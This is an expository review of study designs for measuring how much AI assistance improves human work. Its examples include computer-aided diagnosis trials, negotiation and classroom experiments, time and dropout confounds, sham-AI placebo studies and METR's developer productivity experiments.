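A handbook could not easily match the timing and detail of the assistant's help. The company already had technical documentation, but the assistant could link to a relevant page while the customer was waiting. It saved the most time on moderately rare problems, shortening those chats by 14%, compared with about 10% for the most common ones. An agent may know the answer to a common question by heart but would have to search a long manual for a rare one. The assistant also gave agents repeated practice, because they could try a suggestion and see how the customer reacted. A supervisor beside every agent could do the same but would cost far more.

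A handbook could probably teach the general habits, then, but not provide help with a particular customer's problem. The study doesn't show how much of the 15% gain came from each. To find out, the company would have had to turn the best agents' conversations into a guide and give it to a group without the assistant.

### How training changes the measured effect of AI

Training inflates the apparent effect of AI to the extent that it would also have helped people without AI. On the shoe tasks, the inflation could not have been large, since consultants who used AI without the overview achieved 88% of the gain. In customer support, the outage results make it unlikely that the three-hour session alone accounts for most of the improvement. Inflation is a more serious possibility in the law exam, where AI users improved only if they were trained.

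The law exam is also the best evidence that training can enable an effect that access alone does not produce. The training took only ten minutes, but an employer who buys licences without it should not expect the same gain.

Training may also teach people early what they would eventually learn for themselves. The customer support agents who were most sceptical at first followed less than 20% of the assistant's suggestions, but that share had grown by more than half by the fifth month, with no further training. A short trial with untrained people would miss any benefit that takes months of use to develop. However, people can follow more suggestions without using them well. The most skilled agents also came to follow more of them, even though the quality of their work had declined, and the consultants who saw the prompting overview did worst on the brand task. An employer who trains staff to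 use AI should therefore test them on problems that the AI gets wrong as well as those it gets right.

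## Could the same guidance without AI do as well?

Researchers can test this with a matched-guidance control, a comparison group that gets the same guidance on paper or from a person. Doctors tried something similar in the 1980s, using a much simpler kind of computer program than today's AI.

### Diagnosing abdominal pain

A patient with sudden abdominal pain may need an emergency operation or recover without one, and the first doctor to see the patient is often inexperienced. In 1972, F. T. de Dombal and colleagues in Leeds first reported a program to help diagnose such patients. It compared each new patient with records of earlier ones and estimated how likely each diagnosis was using Bayes's theorem, a rule for updating probabilities in light of evidence.

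*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) tested a diagnostic program at eight British hospitals with 16,737 patients. Doctors recorded each patient's details on a structured form, which they or an assistant could then enter into the computer. The first doctor's diagnosis matched the final one in 45.6% of cases before the hospitals had the system and in 65.3% afterwards.

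At four of the hospitals, Adams and colleagues also tried to find out which part of the system was responsible. They divided 112 doctors into four groups, which used the form alone, the form with the computer, the form with feedback on their performance, or all three. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7% with the form alone, and to 64.8% with the form and the computer. The gain with the form alone was therefore 11 points, or 58% of the 19-point gain with both. With all three, every hospital averaged at least 68%. Adams and colleagues don't report an average for doctors who had the form and feedback but no computer, which would show how much a hospital could achieve without the computer.

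Part of the improvement came from doctors recording a diagnosis more often. Adams and colleagues counted a missing diagnosis as an error, and across the whole trial the share of patients with no initial diagnosis fell from 14% to 2%. A form without AI may be enough to prompt a doctor to record one.

The 11-point effect attributed to the form is less certain than the 8-point effect attributed to the computer, because it comes from comparing one period with an earlier one. Friedman and Wyatt (2014) show the problem with an invented hospital that starts reminding doctors to prescribe antibiotics to surgical patients. The infection rate falls from 10% to 5%, but new staff or meetings about infection could have caused the fall. When they add a randomly chosen control group, the rate falls by 5 points among patients whose doctors get reminders and by 2 points among the rest. Other changes between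 the two periods could likewise have inflated the form's apparent effect. The comparison between doctors with and without the computer avoids this problem because both groups worked in the later period, although Adams and colleagues do not say that they assigned doctors at random.

Graham Sutton's 1989 review, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, was much more critical of the computer. Sutton attributed much of the improvement to structured data collection and some to feedback, and urged researchers to work on those instead. Sutton's *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (1989) reported a separate test on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals, in which two versions of the program were right in 48% to 62% of cases, while clinicians were right in 65%.

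A program can still help people who are more accurate than it is if it makes different mistakes and they can tell when to trust it. The doctors in the earlier trial also started at only 46% accuracy, so they had more to gain than the Scottish clinicians. The form probably produced a large part of the improvement, and the computer probably added something for junior doctors.

### The checklist effect

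Researchers who evaluate clinical decision aids call the benefit of the data-collection form itself the checklist effect. DistillerSR's *Checklist Effect*, an entry in a software company's glossary, defines it as the improvement in medical decisions from more complete and structured data collection. A doctor who has to record where the pain began will ask the patient about it, and the answer may settle the diagnosis before the computer has calculated anything.

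Any tool that asks for information before giving advice can help through its questions alone. If a chatbot asks a claims handler for the date, cause and cost of the damage before drafting a report, it also gives the handler a checklist. Researchers who compare that handler with a colleague who has neither chatbot nor checklist will attribute the benefit of the checklist to the AI.

The usual remedy is to make both groups answer the questions. *Computer-Based Driving in Dementia Decision Tool With Mail Support*, a trial of a tool that advises doctors about driving by patients with dementia, required doctors in both groups to enter clinical data about each patient, so data entry alone could not explain a difference between the groups. The researchers also randomised doctors rather than patients, because a doctor who had learned from the tool might apply the lesson to patients in the control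 group. A checklist poses the same problem, since people can remember it when they no longer have it.

### Preparing for a negotiation

A large experiment with modern AI shows how easily a study can omit this comparison. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026) gave 800 people 15 minutes to prepare for a negotiation. A fictional aid organisation wanted to deliver food to a refugee camp, but the militia member who controlled the camp wanted his own guards to run the distribution. The facts were spread across 15 documents totalling nearly 7,000 words.

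Everyone then answered written questions. They could use their notes and any material they had produced with the AI, but not the documents. The main score was the share of relevant points their answers covered, judged against lists that experienced negotiators had drawn up.

Ma and colleagues randomly assigned people to four conditions:

- documents and a notepad, with no AI
- the same, plus a chatbot that had access to all the documents
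- the chatbot plus a scaffold, a structured set of headings for analysing a negotiation, which the AI had already filled in
- the chatbot plus the same scaffold, which started empty and filled up as the person talked to the AI

Taken together, the three AI groups covered 3.65 percentage points more than the unaided group. The two groups with the scaffold covered 2.36 points more than the group with only the chatbot. If every participant counts equally, these figures imply that the chatbot alone added about 2.3 points to unaided work and the chatbot with the scaffold added about 4.6.

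No group had the scaffold without AI, although it would have been easy to provide. Ma and colleagues adapted the scaffold from a field manual for humanitarian negotiators, which tells readers to separate what each side demands from what it needs, and to list where the sides agree and disagree. A fifth group could have received a blank sheet with those steps as headings. A gain of 2 points in that group would have shown that the AI added clear value even for people with the scaffold, whereas a gain of 4.6 would have shown that the organisation could do without the AI.

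The scaffold may have worked as a checklist. The test asked about both sides' non-negotiable limits, their common ground and their main conflicts, which are the kinds of thing the scaffold told people to look for. People with the scaffold covered about 8 points more of the main conflicts and 6 points more of the militia member's limits than the chatbot group did, but they were not detectably better at foreseeing what could go wrong with their own proposals.

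Even the 2.36 points may not be the effect of structure alone. For people with the scaffold, the software also highlighted relevant passages in the documents, and it filled in the scaffold using a different AI model from the chatbot's. Dropout differed too, with about 45% of the scaffold group finishing and entering the analysis, compared with 55% of the chatbot group and 48% of the unaided group. If the scaffold led less persistent people to quit, those who remained would have scored higher anyway. The groups had similar recorded characteristics, but the confidence interval for the scaffold's effect runs from 0.11 to 4.61, so a small bias could account for the result.

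### Printed questions matched to the AI's

A school study did include a group that received similar guidance without AI. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (Gousopoulos, 2026) compared three ways of teaching 270 secondary-school students to decide how a community should respond to climate change. One group investigated the problem with a chatbot that asked them questions and pressed them for evidence but would not make the decision for them. A second group carried out the same investigation with help from a teacher and printed questions, which Gousopoulos matched as closely as possible to the chatbot's. The third group had ordinary teacher-led lessons.

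All three groups used the same facts and case materials for the same number of teaching hours. Before and after the lessons, students completed worksheets on seven steps of decision-making, from defining the problem to monitoring the results. Each step earned 1 to 4 points, so totals could range from 7 to 28.

Scores rose by 5.99 points with the chatbot, 4.63 with the printed questions and 2.59 with ordinary lessons. The chatbot group therefore gained 3.40 points more than the group that had ordinary lessons. The investigation with printed questions accounted for 2.04 of those points, or 60%, and the chatbot added the other 1.36. Without the printed-questions group, Gousopoulos could have reported an AI effect of 3.40 points, two and a half times as large.

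The matching was imperfect because only the chatbot group had a briefing on AI. The briefing covered how to write prompts and how to check claims against the sources provided, and the advice on checking claims might have helped the other students too.

A more serious weakness is that Gousopoulos assigned whole classes rather than individual students. With 90 students in each group, there can have been only a few classes, and one very good teacher could produce a difference of this size. The statistical tests treat the students as independent, which overstates the certainty of the result. The printed-question group also began 0.41 points ahead of the chatbot group and finished 0.95 behind, so the AI's advantage is smaller in final scores than in gains.

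The table sets these results beside those of the other two experiments. "Guidance" means the form, the scaffold or the guided investigation.

| Study and measure | Neither | Guidance only | AI or computer only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues: first diagnosis correct | 45.7% | 56.7% | not tested | 64.8% |
| Ma and colleagues: coverage above the unaided group, in points | 0 | not tested | about 2.3 | about 4.6 |
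| Gousopoulos: gain in score, in points | 2.59 | 4.63 | not tested | 5.99 |

The two studies with a guidance-only group both suggest that guidance alone can deliver somewhat more than half of the gain from guidance combined with an AI or computer. This agreement is probably a coincidence, since the studies used different tasks and very different technology, and neither reports randomly assigning individuals. Both show that including a guidance-only group is practical. They also suggest that the AI or computer added something beyond the paper version.

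None of the three experiments fills every column, so none can show how much guidance and AI strengthen each other. The hospital trial could hardly have tested the computer alone, because the program needed the details that the form collected.

### Help that nobody can print in advance

Defenders of AI can reply that a printed control leaves out the most useful kind of help, which is feedback on the person's own work. A printed list can remind a claims handler to state the date of the damage, but it can't show that the date in the handler's draft contradicts the repair invoice. Gousopoulos makes a similar argument about the classroom, where a chatbot can follow a student's reasoning and question its weak points.

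The school results fit this argument only loosely. The chatbot's advantage over printed questions was largest for planning how to carry out a decision and how to monitor it, where persistent questioning could well help. But the advantage was very small for comparing alternatives, where individual challenges should help too.

A person can provide much of the help that, as the reply rightly says, paper cannot. A supervisor could read and comment on each draft, and the company could compare those comments with the chatbot's. If the supervisor's group did as well as the chatbot's, the AI would be replaceable in Clark's sense, though probably still cheaper than the supervisor.

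Matching the guidance stops being meaningful when the control group receives the AI's own work. In the negotiation experiment, everyone who had the completed scaffold saw the same analysis, which the AI had written in advance. Ma and colleagues could have printed it and given it to the unaided group. If that group had then scored just as well, the result would have shown that people can read an analysis as easily on paper as on a screen, but not that they could do without AI.

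The blank scaffold is different because its headings come from a general handbook for humanitarian negotiators and would suit the next negotiation as well as this one. A workable rule is to give both groups any guidance that someone could have written before seeing the particular case or draft, and to count help that depends on the case as the AI's contribution. With more effort, more guidance can be written in advance. An insurer that handles thousands of similar claims can print answers to the most common questions, but an aid worker facing an unfamiliar militia has no similar cases to prepare from.

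Researchers can also test whether it matters that the comments are tailored to each draft. The insurance company could give some handlers the chatbot's comments on their own drafts and others its comments on a colleague's draft. If both groups improved equally, the comments would be working as a general checklist, which the company could print and hand out instead of using the chatbot.

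## Do extra time, effort or expectations explain the difference?

Two groups with the same guidance may still differ in how long they work, how hard they try and how well they expect to do. Any of these differences could raise the AI group's scores even if the AI's answers were useless.

### What an extra minute is worth

In a fixed-time experiment, extra time can't explain a difference in scores, but researchers can't tell whether AI would have let people finish sooner. When people choose when to stop, AI may change their scores, the time they take or both.

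Suppose the insurance company lets its claims handlers stop when they like. Those with the chatbot average 58 marks in 40 minutes, and those without it average 50 in 30 minutes. If each extra minute of unassisted work is worth 0.4 marks, the handlers without the chatbot would have averaged 54 in 40 minutes, so the extra time could account for 4 of the 8 marks between the groups.

This calculation assumes that handlers who stopped after 30 minutes would have kept improving their reports at the same rate, but they may have stopped because they had nothing to add. To measure how much an extra minute improves a report, the company would have to assign working times at random. Comparing slow handlers with fast ones wouldn't work, because slow handlers may be more careful or may be struggling.

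The answer also depends on which working time the company holds constant. If each minute with the chatbot adds 0.7 marks, chatbot users would have scored 51 marks after 30 minutes. The chatbot would then add 4 marks to a 40-minute report but only 1 mark to a 30-minute report. If the chatbot itself led people to work longer, its full effect is 8 marks and 10 extra minutes.

### Physicians who took longer with GPT-4

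Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, gave 92 physicians written cases and asked how they would manage each patient, for example which tests or treatments they would order. All could use the internet and their usual reference works, and half could also use GPT-4. They had an hour for up to five cases and decided how long to spend on each.

Physicians with GPT-4 earned 43.0% of the available points, and those without it earned 35.7%. The estimated gain was 6.5 percentage points after adjusting for differences between physicians and cases. But the GPT-4 group also spent longer on each case, roughly 13 minutes instead of 11 and a half.

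In the journal version, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, physicians scored about 0.6 points more for each additional minute they spent on a case, so two extra minutes would add about 1.2 points. Adjusting for time reduced the gain from 6.5 points to 5.4. Each extra minute would have to add more than 3 points for time to explain the whole gain. Extra time is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain, although the adjusted figure is only a rough guide because physicians chose how long to spend.

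Each group had 46 physicians working under the same one-hour limit, so their total points can also be roughly compared. The GPT-4 group completed 178 cases and the control group 197. Multiplying cases by average scores suggests that the GPT-4 group earned about 9% more points in total, although its average score per case was 20% higher. The average per case is more relevant for a physician who can take as long as each patient needs, but the total matters more when many patients are waiting.

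Longer answers may also have raised scores, since graders gave points for correct suggestions and took none away for wrong ones. The gain was 3.3 points after adjusting for both time and answer length, according to the article's supplement. That figure may be too low, since an answer can be longer because GPT-4 mentioned something the physician had missed.

The journal article suggests that consulting GPT-4 may have acted as a "time out" in which physicians thought more carefully about the patient. It proposes testing this with a control group told to pause and consider other factors without AI. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, so physicians could have achieved the whole gain by adopting its answers without extra reflection, though the trial doesn't show how many did.

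An earlier trial by the same group, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested diagnosis instead. Physicians with GPT-4 took no longer than those without it, and their median score was 76%, against 74%. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review that compares the two trials, points out that the tasks, the information provided or the scoring could also explain why the results differed, so the trials don't establish that GPT-4 helps only when it makes physicians slow down.

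### Ten minutes or thirty

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, assigned working time at random, so they could measure its effect instead of guessing it. Their 393 participants imagined being city councillors. A company that had contaminated the town's water offered to deal with the problem if the council dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents, some more trustworthy than others, and wrote an essay explaining whether they would accept the offer.

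Zhi and colleagues gave some participants 10 minutes and others 30, and everyone worked until the time ran out. They also varied when participants could use a chatbot that had access to the documents. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements about their trustworthiness, and lost points for errors and repetition.

| Access to the chatbot | Score after 10 minutes | Score after 30 minutes | Difference |
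|---|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout scored 0.74 points more than people who never had it. With 30 minutes, they scored 1.05 points less. The effect of access clearly depended on the time available (p < 0.001), but no direct comparison of having and not having the chatbot was statistically significant at either length, so the experiment is only weak evidence that AI makes unhurried work worse.

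An extra minute added about 0.15 points for people without the chatbot and 0.06 points for people who had it throughout, so an analyst who applied one rate to both groups would misjudge how much of the difference time explains. The rates may differ partly because, when given the longer period, people who had the chatbot from the start added almost no arguments beyond those it had given them, whereas people without it added about two.

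In a pilot with no time limit, participants took 20 minutes on average. If scores rise steadily between 10 and 30 minutes, people with and without the chatbot would score about the same at 20 minutes. Researchers who tested only one time limit could therefore have found a gain, a loss or no difference, depending on the limit they chose.

Extra time may also bring no benefit. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned beginners who were studying a technical subject with ChatGPT to study for a minimum of three or four hours a day for three days. Those with the four-hour minimum averaged 37% in the final exam, and those with the three-hour minimum averaged 38%. Some found the extra hour frustrating, and requiring people to study longer doesn't guarantee that they concentrate for longer.

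### The same time, spent differently

AI can change how people use their time even when there is a time limit. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use AI. Students couldn't leave until the session had lasted 50 minutes, so they had little reason to rush. Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task.

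On a test taken immediately afterwards without AI or notes, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group, which scored 56.3%. A week later, they were 3.9 points ahead, though that gap could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Extra study time can't explain either result, because the groups studied for the same amount of time.

The students allowed AI reported spending less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching for information. The shift was about 5 percentage points, or roughly a minute and a half. Control students' test scores rose by about 26 points during the session. Even if all of that improvement came from the 14 or 15 minutes they spent reading and searching, each minute added less than 2 points on average, so the extra minute and a half would account for less than 3 points of the 7.2-point difference.

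Cheating may account for a little more of the difference. Students in the AI group broke the rules of the first test more often, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this contributed 1.2 to 1.6 points. Much of the rest may have come from the AI's explanations, since students most often asked it to explain concepts.

AI can also reduce effort. Contractor and Reyes classified 9% of AI users as having the chatbot do the work for them. These students spent about 15% less time on the task than those who used it mainly for explanations, and graders rated their essays far above the control group's. That advantage was gone a week later, when everyone wrote without AI. Very few students were in this group and they had chosen to work this way, so they might have learned little without AI too.

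### Similar quality in less time

In the 2023 trial, 60 law students each did two tasks with GPT-4 and two without, and the AI mainly saved time (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*). The researchers told students to imagine a client worried about fees, and to stop once they would be comfortable submitting the work to a supervising lawyer. They paid a flat rate, so students earned nothing extra by working longer.

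| Task | Grade without GPT-4 (out of 4) | Grade with GPT-4 | Minutes without GPT-4 | Minutes with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court complaint | 3.14 | 3.31 | 161 | 122 |
| Contract | 3.00 | 3.24 | 70 | 48 |
| Employee handbook section | 3.20 | 3.26 | 37 | 29 |
| Memo to a client | 2.92 | 2.85 | 244 | 216 |

All four time savings were statistically significant, but only one improvement in quality was, on the contract. The instructions probably explain part of this difference. If students with and without GPT-4 stop at the same standard, their grades will be similar and the AI's help will appear as saved time. If everyone had worked on the complaint for 161 minutes, the GPT-4 group might have produced a much better one. The trial therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 couldn't improve legal work, and its results are too old to be strong evidence of what current models can do.

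The time savings are also less certain than the grades. Choi and colleagues graded the work without knowing who had used GPT-4, but the students recorded their own time and knew when they were using GPT-4. Time is even harder to record when an AI agent works while its user does something else.

### People who leave before the end

Uneven dropout can undo the balance that random assignment creates, as it may have in the negotiation experiment. Anand and Idan's main experiment compared two groups of students, mostly engineers. The AI group could study only with the free version of ChatGPT, while the control group could use anything except large language models. Before the final exam, 20 people left the control group and 9 left the AI group. Among those who stayed, the AI group averaged 56% and the control group 48%.

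Dropout alone could produce such a gap. Suppose that AI has no effect and that each group starts with 90 students, half of whom would score 75% and half 25%, which is about the spread of scores in the real exam. If 20 strong students leave the control group, its average falls from 50% to 43%. If the 9 who leave the AI group are a mix of strong and weak students, its average stays at about 50%. AI then seems to add 7 points. If the 20 who leave the control group are all weak students instead, its average rises to 57% and AI seems to lower scores.

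The real dropout was probably not so one-sided, but nobody knows which group it favoured. Most of the students who left the control group cited illness or scheduling conflicts. Anand and Idan think that studying without AI had made them less motivated, and write that the dropout biased the results in favour of the AI group. It could equally have favoured the control group, if the least motivated students left and this raised the average of those who remained.

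Excluding people who didn't take the exam creates a risk of bias, although Anand and Idan argue that it prevents missing scores from driving the result mechanically. They also adjusted for scores on an earlier test and found no significant differences in the groups' recorded characteristics. This makes a large bias less likely, but it doesn't rule out a difference in motivation. The prize may have contributed to such a difference, because the top 10% in the exam won an extra $150, and control students who expected ChatGPT users to win had less reason to carry on.

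Failing to finish a task can cause the same problem as leaving a study. Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, tested a design tool made by their employer, Figma, with 50 designers and 50 product managers. Access to the tool cut completion times by about 20%, but this figure covers only completed tasks. The tool also raised the completion rate for the hardest task by 20 percentage points overall and by 38 points among product managers. If the additional finishers were slower than average, they would have raised the AI group's average time, and the saving for people who could finish with or without the tool would be larger than 20%.

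Researchers can limit uneven dropout by giving both groups similar chores. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) asked more than 400 professionals to do two short writing tasks online, and gave half of them access to ChatGPT for the second. Having to sign up for ChatGPT between the tasks might have made impatient people quit. If only the AI group had faced this chore, that group would have ended up with more patient people, who might also write better. Noy and Zhang therefore had the control group sign up for an unrelated tool.

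This made the interruption similar for both groups, but it couldn't make the second task equally pleasant. According to Contractor and Reyes, Noy and Zhang found that people with ChatGPT enjoyed the task 0.47 standard deviations more. Contractor and Reyes' own students enjoyed studying about 11% more with AI, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.063). Enjoyment may lead people to try harder, and any improvement that follows is part of the AI's effect. But that improvement might fade once the novelty wears off, and a single session can't show whether it does.

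Letting all participants use AI at some point also gives them less reason to drop out. Choi and colleagues lost 22 participants and replaced them from a waiting list, but both groups could use GPT-4 for at least part of the study.

### AI that does nothing

Expecting help from an AI might improve performance even if the AI does not. Researchers can isolate this effect with a sham AI, a system they describe as AI but that gives no help. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch and colleagues, 2022) reports two such experiments, with 369 and 100 people. Participants solved word puzzles, sometimes believing that an AI was adapting the puzzles to them, though the difficulty never changed. They expected to do better with the supposed AI and still thought afterwards that it had helped.

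People with higher expectations solved more puzzles. This doesn't show that believing in the AI improved anyone's score, because people who are good at puzzles have reason to expect a high one. According to *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), the sham AI made no difference to objective performance in Kosch's research.

Kloft and colleagues tried to lower people's expectations of a sham AI by describing it negatively. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same* (2023), they report that participants expected to do better with it regardless of the description. Telling participants that an AI system is unreliable may therefore not remove their optimism about it. The sham AI also affected how participants behaved during the task, so expectations can sometimes change behavior as well as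 opinions.

Von Felten and colleagues' own experiment used a much simpler task. They asked 28 students to click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse, and told them that AI was assisting the mouse in two of the three rounds. To make this convincing, they staged a set-up error and, in one round, had students rest a hand on a fake sensor. Students expected to do better with the supposed AI, but their speed, accuracy, and ratings of workload and ease of use did not measurably change.

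The study was too small to rule out a modest effect, and trying harder may not help much with clicking on targets. Expecting AI to help could matter more in a long task where people are tempted to give up. Von Felten and colleagues describe earlier results as mixed, with faster reactions in some sham-AI studies and no improvement in others. On this evidence, expectations are a serious problem for studies that ask people how much AI helped them, but a doubtful explanation for large gains in work scored by graders who don't know who used AI.

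Contractor and Reyes' results also suggest that optimism about AI does not explain the difference. Students who had been allowed to use AI did better on the test but did not rate their own knowledge any higher. If optimism had raised their test scores, it should have raised their self-ratings at least as much.

Expectations can also affect the control group, which usually knows that others have AI. Control students in that experiment thought that AI would have raised their scores in the second test by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the actual effect. People who believe they are at such a disadvantage may stop trying. Sham-AI experiments can't measure this discouragement if every participant uses the supposed AI at some point, as the students did in von Felten and colleagues' experiment.

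A convincing sham chatbot is also hard to build, since people soon notice if it doesn't answer their questions. The insurance company could instead ask all its handlers how well they expect to do, after they learn which group they are in but before they start work. If the two groups expected similar marks, optimism about the chatbot or disappointment at going without it would be unlikely to explain a gap in their results.

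## What can be measured when workers already rely on AI?

Expectations can also affect who takes part in a study. Workers who believe they need AI may refuse to join an experiment that could take it away. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had this problem in the second of two experiments with software developers (METR, 2026).

### Slower with AI, but feeling faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first experiment, run in early 2025 with 16 developers who worked on large open-source projects. They had contributed to their projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. When they allowed it, developers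 could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of almost 40%.

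The raw difference in average times was larger, at 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder. The 19% figure adjusts for this using the developers' forecasts of how long each task would take without AI. The developers made those forecasts before they knew which tasks would allow AI, so using them doesn't bias the comparison. There was also little contamination, as the researchers found only three breaches of the ban on AI in 54 screen recordings.

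People who are free to ignore a tool should be no slower with it if they know when it helps. These developers were slower, so they evidently did not know when the AI helped. Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible reasons for the slowdown, some about how the developers worked and others about what the AI could do.

Unfamiliarity with Cursor is unlikely to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but they slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference. Still, a few dozen hours with an editor can't show what a year of daily use would do. Some developers said that being in a study led them to use AI too much, but developers who reported using it normally also slowed down.

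The type of task probably mattered more. Developers slowed down most on the kinds of task they knew best, where they needed little help. The tasks were also short, because the researchers had asked for work that would take two hours or less.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. They also complained that it lacked experienced contributors' unwritten knowledge of a project.

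These explanations overlap. An unreliable model wastes little time if its user can tell in advance when it will fail, so the slowdown may have required both a weak model and an overconfident user. The experiment had no group that learned when not to use the AI, so we don't know how much of the 19% slowdown better working habits would have removed. The result also doesn't describe current AI, which is far more capable.

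### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started the second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, and METR again randomly chose which tasks allowed AI.

| Experiment | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
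| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Better models may not explain the change from +19% to −18%. The returning developers had also had more time to learn to use AI, were working on different tasks for lower pay, and had chosen to come back when others had not. Both later intervals also include zero. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) call the new data an unreliable signal of how much AI helps.

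The main problem is that a growing share of developers refused to join because they would have had to do about half of their submitted tasks without AI. Those who expected AI to help them most had the most to lose by joining. If they were right about how much it helped them, their absence makes the average time saving look too small.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join told METR that they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

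Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would cut the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If the developer withholds three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining seven would take 14 hours by hand and 12 with AI, a saving of only 14%. Random assignment can't correct this because the developer removes the tasks beforehand, so the experiment gives a fair estimate only for the remaining tasks, which are unrepresentative of the developer's work.

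METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The lower rate gave developers less reason to work without AI, so it probably increased both refusal and withholding and pushed the estimate in the same direction.

Unfinished tasks can bias the comparison in the same way dropouts can. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. If developers gave up on the tasks that were slowest by hand, the tasks they finished without AI would be unusually quick, and AI would again seem to save less time than it does. Giving up on quick but boring tasks would have the opposite effect, though that seems less likely.

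Some developers also used AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, and worked on something else while they waited. Recording the whole wait as time spent on the task would make AI look too slow. Leaving out both the wait and the occasional minutes spent checking on the agent would make AI look too fast. The direction of this bias is unclear. Differences in quality could also bias the results in either direction, since some developers wrote different amounts of documentation or tests when they had AI.

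Because of how developers and tasks were selected, METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on how much AI helped these developers. This assumes that the people and tasks expected to benefit most from AI actually did. The first experiment gives some reason to doubt that, since its developers expected AI to save them a lot of time but worked more slowly with it.

An outside reanalysis of the second dataset partly answers this doubt. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a time saving of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The forecasts therefore seem to contain some information about the actual saving. But TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after finding that higher cut-offs gave larger differences, and did not estimate the uncertainty. TFD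 also reached a rough figure of 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI helped them unusually well, but deliberately used values that lean high. The evidence that the experiment underestimated the saving is stronger than the evidence for any particular correction.

### Claimed speed and claimed value

A survey can include people who would never join such an experiment. In early 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and company founders, about their use of AI. The median respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI. Median answers about the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times as much with AI, depending on the question's wording.

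Workers can get faster without producing more value because AI changes which tasks they choose. Suppose a researcher spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the researcher can claim to be 3.9 times as fast. But if nobody needed the website, the researcher has produced slightly less of value than in an ordinary week. Something similar may happen on a larger scale. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, one study found that developers with AI write much more code but do not release as much new software.

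Even the claims about value are probably too high. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email responded, and people with strong views on AI may have been more willing to respond. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. The researchers could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

The median survey respondent estimated in retrospect that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. At about that time, the developers in the first experiment had a similar impression. They believed AI had cut their time by 20%, which means working 1.25 times as fast, but it had slowed them down. The survey covered different people, so this doesn't prove it wrong, but it shows that a widely shared impression of a gain can be mistaken.

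The median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. This reliance helps explain why researchers struggle to recruit a control group, but it is poor evidence that the tools make workers more productive. After the first experiment, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, perhaps because some of them found that the work took less effort.

### A control group with other AI tools

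Researchers can avoid refusals by withholding one AI product and letting the control group use any other AI tools it has. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues did this in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), an experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. They gave a randomly chosen half of the workers Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds AI to programs for email, documents and meetings. The other half kept their existing technology and could use other AI tools such as ChatGPT.

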